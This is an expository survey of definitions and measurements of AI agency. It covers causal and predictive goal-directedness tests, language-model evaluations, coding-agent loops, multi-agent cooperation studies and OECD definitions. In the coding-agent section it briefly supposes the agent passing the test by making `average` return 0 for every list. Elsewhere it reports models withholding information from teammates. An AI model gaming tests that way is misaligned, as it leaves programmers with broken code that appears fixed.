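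The definition is still in use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes it among seven key definitions from computer science and calls the 1996 paper groundbreaking. Franklin and Graesser also hoped that designers would use the definition as a checklist of essential features. The longer list can help people who disagree about the word "agent", since they can argue about whether a thermostat is one and still agree that it runs continuously and doesn't learn. The list is less helpful for "autonomous", which it defines as exercising control over one's own actions, because people who disagree about George's obedient agent will also disagree about whether it controls its own actions.

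## Causal tests of whether a system is an agent

When a list of properties defines an agent, people can argue about each one, as they did over whether a payroll program has its own agenda. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (*Discovering Agents*, 2022) tried to replace the list with an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

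A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe perfectly because it happens to be the right size, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

The test uses causal graphs. Each point in such a graph stands for something that can vary, and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. Its choice, D, affects where it ends up, X, which affects whether it gets some cheese, U:

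D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- Choosing left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two figures swap and the mouse should choose left. The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, for example by running the same course many times.

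Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how the variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for U is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the policy responds. The mouse's policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese.
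2. Stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it goes, and repeat the changes. The policy no longer responds, so the mouse was adapting because of what its choice would lead to. This makes D a decision.
3. Restore that link, and stop each of the other variables from affecting anything after it. If the policy still responds to changes in a variable's mechanism, the mouse cares about that variable for its own sake. This makes U a goal. X is only a means, because the mouse ignores the ice once its position has no effect on getting the cheese.

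Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One assumption is that every agent responds to every change with the best available policy. Real animals and programs often don't, so the proof covers only ideal agents. The procedure also makes mistakes when other assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share a goal, for example, it labels them as a single agent.

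### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose somebody replaces the heater in a house with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, Kenton and colleagues say it is not an agent. But the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

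| Experiment | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change the heater after the thermostat is finished | The thermostat keeps its old rule | The thermostat is not an agent |
| Tell the designers about the change before they start | They build in a different rule | The thermostat and its design process together are an agent |

The thermostat itself could be the same in both cases. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes the design process, and therefore on whether the change comes early enough for the designers to respond.

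Most reinforcement-learning systems have policies that are frozen after training, so Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. A vacuum cleaner that learns from rewards could stop being an agent when its owner switched off the learning, even if its everyday behaviour stayed the same.

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it matters because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Ferber made a similar point when he credited a reactive robot's intelligence mostly to its designer. This explains well where the thermostat's goal comes from, but it is less useful to someone who has a finished device and wants to classify it.

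### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

An earlier test needs no experiments on the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting what a system does. One treats it as a device, with a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent that pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. If both are equally likely at the start, then

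P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + M)

where G is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and M is the probability that the mechanical ones give to it.

Orseau and his colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A mechanical rule could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number is the better prediction:

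| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, so its path is about e^6.85 ≈ 940 times as probable under the goal-based descriptions as under the mechanical ones. The clumsy triangle also counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle following a mechanical rule would be unlikely to get there.

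The result can depend on which descriptions the observer allows. One triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. Its device score was 64.5 and its agent score was 92.1, where lower is better, so it looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent instead.

They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A purely reactive system can still look strongly like an agent. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

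Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. That seems unlikely for a simple rock, because "it stays where it is" is also a very short mechanical description. The objection is more serious for a complicated system that does well by luck, since observing it in one environment would not reveal that it can't adapt to another.

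### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They consider goal-seekers at every level of competence and use whichever predicts best:

goal-directedness = average log-probability under the best goal-based prediction − average log-probability under random guessing

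If a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each side 50% yields ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

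A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. Suppose the thermostat makes a single choice, on or off, and the goal is to bring the room closer to the set temperature. A working thermostat scores 0.69 because it always makes the better choice, and it still scores 0.69 if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, which makes its choice always the worse one. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score, but for simplicity they don't.

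Another test of the measure used a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. With a single goal square, an agent that followed the best route scored 37.8. With three goal squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more routes succeed and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. With four, it was slightly higher, at 18.9. When the program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the official one.

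The score depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

### Tests on language models

A model may also fail at a task because it isn't capable enough, even if it is trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

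goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, and from this they calculate how tall its towers should be. If random towers average 15 cm, the calculated height is 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

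Everitt and his colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough that they could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

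Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that takes only one measurement may therefore be pursuing a different goal rather than lacking one. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, and they also looked inside the model. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always collected the key and reached the goal. In others the researchers left the key but removed the door. Removing the door is similar to Kenton and colleagues' experiment because it changes what picking up the key achieves. The model mostly adapted, but it still picked up the useless key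 in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from games that keys are worth having.

A small network trained to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity identified around 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

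This evidence is suggestive but limited. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% in the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction was not a better guide to its behaviour overall. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal. When they altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They consider it an open question whether the internal map causes the behaviour.

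### Does agency depend on the frame?

David Abel and colleagues apply the argument of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to any measurement of agency, not just to thermostats. They take four properties, mostly from the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each depends on the choice of reference frame:

- An agent has a boundary. But a person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
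- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- An agent has goals. But one can describe any behaviour as goal-directed, and even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so one person may call it adaptive while another points out that the rule never changes.

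Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, their procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. They also discuss a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good those actions will be. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed graph of this program but only one in a coarser graph. MacDermott and colleagues found a further problem. If someone draws the same causal model without labelling any variables as mechanisms, the procedure finds no agent.

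Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on some choices, but that doesn't make all choices equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet physicists can measure it and convert it between frames. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion rules. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to future work. They also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour, in which case the choice would not be arbitrary.

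Some of the four properties also raise harder problems than others. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with its designers are different systems, so it is unsurprising that they get different verdicts. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case also rests on the other three properties. Their point about goals is harder to answer, because people can agree on a system's boundary and still disagree about its goal. Experiments help settle such disagreements. The broken thermostat would keep choosing 20° whatever effect this had, so under Kenton and colleagues' test it has no goal.

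Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid where every route leads into a black hole, so wandering at random looks the same as trying to get there. This is less of a problem than it seems, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of zero if every choice has the same result. That score is reasonable, since the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence either way.

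Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But the experiment covered only the raw weights of very simple networks. Arghal and colleagues instead studied a model's activity while it worked, and could roughly locate the goal square.

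Their strongest objection is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could swap the cheese for cream cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Each experiment rules out some descriptions, but only ones the experimenter has thought to test.

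## Language-model agents measured against the older definitions

A large language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes part of an agent when developers put it inside a program that carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back to it. In the 2020s, software companies began to sell such programs as agents, usually under their own definitions of the word.

### How a coding agent fixes a test

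Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test checks that a function called `average` returns 0 when it receives an empty list. The surrounding program sends the model a text containing general instructions, a description of each available tool, and the programmer's request. The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The program runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The work might go like this:

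| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the test | It expects 0 for an empty list |
| 2 | Read the function | It divides the sum by the length of the list |
| 3 | Edit the function to return `None` for an empty list | File saved |
| 4 | Run the test | Failed: expected 0, got `None` |
| 5 | Edit the function to return 0 for an empty list | File saved |
| 6 | Run the test | Passed |

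In its seventh reply, the model makes no tool call. It tells the programmer what it changed, and the loop ends.

In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) calls this a reason-and-act loop because the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers all use such a loop and can also delegate work to other agents.

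Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, express the loop in three lines:

αₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(αₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The initial history h₀ is the task. At each step t, the decision function π, which the model carries out, picks an action αₜ from the history so far. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and ⊕ appends the action and the observation to the history.

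The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it has to reread the record at every step. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) measured this in a pilot, where a customer-service agent read 57 tokens (words or parts of words) for every token it wrote.

### Three working definitions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the developer's code sets the order of steps in advance and the model carries out some of them, whereas an agent is a model that directs its own steps and chooses which tools to use. Many programmers define an agent more briefly as a model that uses tools in a loop. Weber's definition is much broader and includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools.

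The three definitions agree about the coding agent but not about simpler programs:

| System | Anthropic | Tools in a loop | Weber |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt that labels an email as urgent or not | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| A script in which the model summarises an email and then drafts a reply | Workflow | Not an agent | Two agents, one for each step |
| A script that requests an edit, runs the test, and repeats until the test passes | Workflow | Unclear | The part that writes the edits is an agent |
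| The coding agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The third system has a tool and a loop, but the script decides when to run the test, so the model doesn't control the sequence of steps.

Weber wanted a name for the building blocks of larger systems, and the broad definition works well for that. But calling something an agent in this sense tells us almost nothing about what it can do. The email labeller is similar to MYCIN, the medical program that Wooldridge refused to call an agent. Weber acknowledges that other authors require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps.

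Companies' own use of "agent" is more informative. According to Weber, a "copilot" typically picks one action at a time, and the user can see each result and keep or change it. When companies moved from "copilot" to "agent", their products also began to plan and carry out many steps before showing the user the outcome. This is close to what Wooldridge and Jennings call autonomy.

### A standard agent with a written record

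The older definitions predate language-model agents, so applying them takes some interpretation. Wooldridge's formal model is the easiest to apply. In it, a standard agent chooses each action based on everything it has encountered so far. The coding agent fits this well, because the language model receives the whole record before each choice.

The coding agent is not purely reactive. Suppose the edit at step 5 went into an old copy of the file by mistake, so the test at step 6 fails with the same message as at step 4. A purely reactive agent would have to respond the same way both times, and might repeat the useless edit forever. The coding agent can see from its record that it has already tried this edit, and can check whether it has the right file.

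This verdict depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is only the model, and its percept is the whole text it receives, then it is purely reactive, since nothing else from the past affects its choice. The memory is in the surrounding program. It seems more natural to count the model and the program as one agent, because the model can't read a file or run a test without the program.

The record can also outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. In Kim and colleagues' definition, the program then cuts the record short. On a long task, the agent therefore has less memory than Wooldridge's standard agent, and it may repeat a failed attempt that has been cut from the record.

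The coding agent is also reactive and pro-active under the weak notion. It changes its edit in response to the error at step 4, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal. It fits most of Franklin and Graesser's definition, because its edits change what it sees when it next runs the test. It is unclear whether it pursues its *own* agenda, just as it was for their imaginary agent that does whatever George says.

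Russell and Norvig would judge the agent by an outside performance measure. If that measure is only whether this test passes, the agent could do equally well by making `average` return 0 for every list. The programmer presumably wants a function that works, so passing the test is an incomplete measure of success, as the amount of dirt picked up is for a vacuum cleaner.

### Beliefs without a belief store

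The strong notion of agency is harder to apply. Unlike the Procedural Reasoning System, the coding agent has no separate stores for beliefs and intentions, only its record. After step 5, that record contains the original function and both edits, and the model has to infer which version is current. A system with a separate belief store would replace the old fact with the new one.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with knowledge-based systems, which keep the facts that users "tell" them. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this fact for the rest of the session, but not in the next user's session. Changing what the model itself has learned requires further training.

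Intentions pose a similar problem. The model may write that it will fix the function and then run all the other tests, but the basic loop has nothing like the Procedural Reasoning System's stack of plans to make it do so. Some researchers have combined language models with such belief-desire-intention structures, but the coding agent described here does not have them.

The coding agent can meet the first half of Wooldridge and Jennings's "conceptualised or implemented" test, since its developers may well write its instructions in terms of goals and knowledge. It fails the second half because none of its components is a belief or an intention. So it is a strong agent only if being conceptualised in those terms is enough and it also has the social ability that the weak notion requires.

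Researchers could still find something like beliefs in the model's internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do with a model's map of a grid. But a programmer can't correct a belief there directly, as they could in a list of stored facts.

### The case that these agents are not social

A coding agent that works alone deals only with its tools and the programmer. Developers also build systems of several language-model agents, in which one might write code and another review it. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), including Wooldridge, argue that many of these systems lack basic features of a multi-agent system.

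Some researchers accept that language-model agents are reactive and pro-active, but deny that these agents are natively social. Developers train most models in isolation to respond to users, rather than to cooperate or compete with one another. A prompt then gives each model a role, and an orchestrator or a fixed workflow passes text between them. Any cooperation therefore comes largely from the developer's script. In some systems, the "agents" only answer the same question separately, and the program takes a majority vote.

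Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition requires an agent to interact with others, but it doesn't specify how it must acquire this ability. A model that learned to negotiate by reading about human negotiations would qualify if it could actually negotiate. The lack of social training could therefore explain bad social behaviour, but La Malfa and colleagues still need evidence that the behaviour is bad.

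La Malfa and colleagues take some of their evidence from a study by Cemri and colleagues of why systems of language-model agents fail. They cite its finding that 37% of the failures came from misalignment between agents or problems with coordination. Most of the failures therefore had other causes, and the figure doesn't measure how often the systems fail.

Failures were also reported in Camel, a system in which two models write prompts for each other. The models sometimes swapped roles by accident, repeated instructions or got stuck exchanging messages endlessly. Camel dates from 2023, so these failures are weak evidence about newer models.

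Their second complaint is that developers build environments around language models. They reviewed about 110 papers from 2023 to April 2025 on benchmarks and evaluations. In most of these papers, the environment was partially observable, deterministic and discrete, and the large majority represented it as text. Traditional multi-agent researchers made few assumptions about what kind of agent would enter an environment, so a robot or a simple rule-based program could take part too.

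La Malfa and colleagues add that an environment involving language models can't be fully deterministic, because the models may respond differently to the same input. This is true when other models are part of an agent's environment. It doesn't apply to the coding agent working alone, because the same edit to the same file can have the same result every time, even if the agent's choice of edit was unpredictable.

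A third complaint is that the agents mostly take turns or work in parallel without affecting each other. In older multi-agent systems, each agent runs independently, so new information may arrive while it is busy. Two coding agents working this way might edit the same file at once and would need a way to prevent or resolve the conflict. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly modelled or discussed such asynchronous interaction, compared with a list of more than 1,400 papers on systems of language-model agents.

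The agents also usually communicate in ordinary language. Bădică and colleagues compare this with older agent languages, using the example of a buyer agent that asks a shop agent for the price of an item. In the older style, the buyer sends a structured message with a label that marks it as a request. A language-model agent can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!" and leave the shop agent to interpret the request. This is much more flexible, because the two agents don't have to agree on a vocabulary beforehand, but the messages are easier to misunderstand.

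La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view, held by many developers, that an orchestrator is enough and models don't need social training. This view is reasonable when one company controls all the agents and wants them to finish a single job. It is less convincing when the agents belong to different companies, since each may want something different and no orchestrator has authority over all of them.

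### Can they tell what another agent believes?

An agent that negotiates or cooperates often has to work out what others know. La Malfa and colleagues say that language models notoriously fail at this, based partly on tests from 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these tests, by Tomer Ullman. In the usual version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed to recognise that the transparent bag changed what the person believed.

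Newer models do much better. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models released since May 2024, along with ten people, on a game in which players watch objects move between containers. Suppose a teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves the room. Someone then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. If the teammate will have to name what is in the box, the player should spend half a point to tell them. But if the teammate had stayed and seen the change, the player should save the half point by saying nothing.

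Models older than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. The most recent models matched the human participants at judging what others knew or believed. When they could reason in writing first, even older models did well on these tasks, and the best models were nearly perfect. But without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising when it lacked information itself, though the human participants could do this.

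Ackerman's game tests whether a player can act on another's belief, so it is more relevant to agents than a test that only asks about beliefs. The ten people came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman doesn't claim that they represent people in general.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which two copies of a model tried to choose the same word from a list without communicating. Each copy had a profession, and some of the words related to it. If only the first copy knows the other's profession, it should pick the word that fits the second copy's profession, because the second copy doesn't know the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time both in this condition and when each copy knew the other's profession. When neither knew, even this model struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other copy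 knew. Most of the 14 models did far worse, but nearly all of those were small or medium-sized.

Performance also falls when beliefs are nested inside other beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many earlier questions of this type could be answered from a single event, such as all four people seeing the cake move together. In its own questions, each level of belief depends on a different event. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on those with four levels. People answered only a third of the questions correctly overall, though they weren't allowed to reread the stories.

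As of late 2026, the strongest models can usually work out what another agent knows in a simple situation, especially if they can reason in writing. The 2023 results therefore no longer support a general claim that language models can't do this. Deeply nested beliefs, as in the question about Amy's cake, remain difficult, but an agent that can't answer that question isn't necessarily less social than a person.

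### The team of experts

In May 2026, a year after the critical paper appeared, Wooldridge gave a more positive account in a keynote at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. The abstract, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (Wooldridge, 2026), describes the field's original metaphor of a team of experts solving a problem that none could solve alone. It cites Google DeepMind's co-Scientist as a system structured "in exactly the way that was envisaged decades ago".

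This doesn't necessarily conflict with the argument of La Malfa and colleagues. Researchers originally called the field "cooperative distributed problem solving", and it later broadened to cover everything that happens when AI systems interact. A team of experts with a common goal fits the earlier idea, even if a developer assigns all the roles. But in Wooldridge's 1999 account, social ability meant dealing with others who have their own goals, and a system can be structured as an expert team without being able to do that. The abstract doesn't describe how well the agents in co-Scientist understand or bargain with each other.

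Bădică and colleagues give a mixed assessment of language-model agents on the four properties of the weak notion of agency. They think the agents can certainly be reactive, and that the ability to make plans suggests some pro-activeness. Natural language also gives the agents a powerful medium for social ability. But they doubt that the agents are autonomous, because the agents depend on prompts and can behave unpredictably. They also suggest that many current systems may be sophisticated distributed applications rather than multi-agent systems in the classical sense.

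Needing a prompt seems, by itself, a weak reason to deny that an agent is autonomous. The coding agent needs somebody to give it a task, but so did the cinema-booking program that Jennings and Wooldridge used to illustrate autonomy. A better test is how much the agent can do with a task before it needs help.

Bădică and colleagues also compare software tools with "artifacts", which earlier multi-agent researchers used to structure an environment. An artifact is a lasting object, such as a shared calendar, that several agents can observe and change. A tool is more like an ability an agent can call on, and often has no state. The contrast is smaller for the coding agent because, although its editing tool may keep no state, the files it changes remain after it has finished, and other agents can read them.

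### When several agents do better than one

If language-model agents could work together well, we might expect a team to do better than a single agent. The largest controlled test of this is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of a 2025 preprint. It tested 260 configurations across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, varying how the agents worked together while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

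They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. The members of a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The preprint gives these average success rates:

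| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Computer commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |

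Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to happen in order. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent, and used up its budget on messages.

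Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. They estimated that extra agents stop being useful once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. On the two sets of programming tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases.

The exact threshold is less certain than this suggests. It comes from dividing one coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and converting the result back into a success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is uncertain. The 16 cases used only 20 tasks each and came from the same data as the final statistical model. The averages in the table also include an exception in office work, where the best teams did slightly better than a single agent that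 already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The published abstract describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on a different task, helping a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations. With the main simulated customer, the team never did better than a single agent, and in the main analysis its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points.

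However, their orchestrator had to plan without seeing the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered the database agent to change something, the agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The result may therefore reflect a badly designed team. In one case, changing the simulated customer turned a tie into a 10-point advantage for the team.

Neither experiment measures social ability directly. The researchers chose the roles and decided who could talk to whom, and all the agents had the same goal. No agent had to persuade another or decide whether to accept an offer. The big improvement in financial analysis shows that dividing up the work can help, but it doesn't show that the agents understood each other. The failures in Minecraft don't show a lack of understanding either, because a team of people might also waste time if they split a three-step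 job.

*CooperBench* (2026) comes closer because it gives two coding agents one feature each to add and makes them coordinate. For every model tested, the pair succeeded less often than one agent adding both features, and letting the pair exchange messages did not raise their success rate. Because the two features were separate jobs, the failure is better evidence of trouble with coordination.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests whether agents fail to help each other because they can't or because they don't try. Eight models worked in groups, were told to maximise the group's revenue, and lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate the two explanations, the researchers automated one side of the communication between agents, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they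 gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing made these models more cooperative, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the skill. Both o3 models date from 2025, but the results suggest that developers can correct some social failures without the new kind of pre-training that La Malfa and colleagues recommend.

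## The OECD's definitions and the dispute over "agentic AI"

A coding agent can work alone or as part of a team directed by an orchestrator. Some people call both "agentic AI", while others use the term only for the team. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that issues principles for AI policy, tried to clarify the terms in a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026).

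### Counting what the definitions have in common

The OECD collected existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, identified their most common features, and matched these to the parts of its own definition of an AI system. That definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objective may be explicit or implicit. AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

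PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on a marketing news site, gives the results for 18 sources that define AI agents:

| Part of the AI system definition | How often it appears in definitions of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Objectives | All 18 |
| Outputs, typically actions | All 18 |
| Autonomy | In most |
| Influence on the environment | Frequently |
| Adaptiveness | Frequently |
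| Inference | Frequently, but often only implied |
| Data and input | 4 |

All 18 sources agree on two features, objectives and outputs, but these can't distinguish agents from other AI systems because every AI system has both, even a program that labels emails as urgent. Autonomy is more useful, but the OECD's definition already allows AI systems to vary in autonomy. None of the seven parts concerns other agents, so these counts can't show how many sources require social ability.

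The comparison is also slightly circular. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the OECD's 2019 account of an AI system was almost identical to Russell and Norvig's account of an agent. If every AI system is an agent in Russell and Norvig's broad sense, the term "AI agent" is useful only if it means something narrower.

### One agent or several

The OECD summarises its definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in a blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapts as its inputs and circumstances change. Agentic AI "generally refers to" several co-ordinated agents that split up tasks and pursue complex objectives for long periods with little human supervision.

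Here is how these compare with Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency:

| | Weak notion, 1995 | OECD: AI agent | OECD: agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No direct intervention, and some control over its own actions and state | Some autonomy | Minimal supervision over long periods |
| Response to the environment | Responds to changes in good time | Adapts to changing inputs and contexts | Copes with open-ended, less predictable environments |
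| Goals | Takes the initiative in pursuing them | Pursues specific goals | Breaks complex objectives into smaller tasks |
| Other agents | Interacts through a communication language | Not required | Agents collaborate |
| Tools | Not mentioned | Used as needed | Available to the individual agents |

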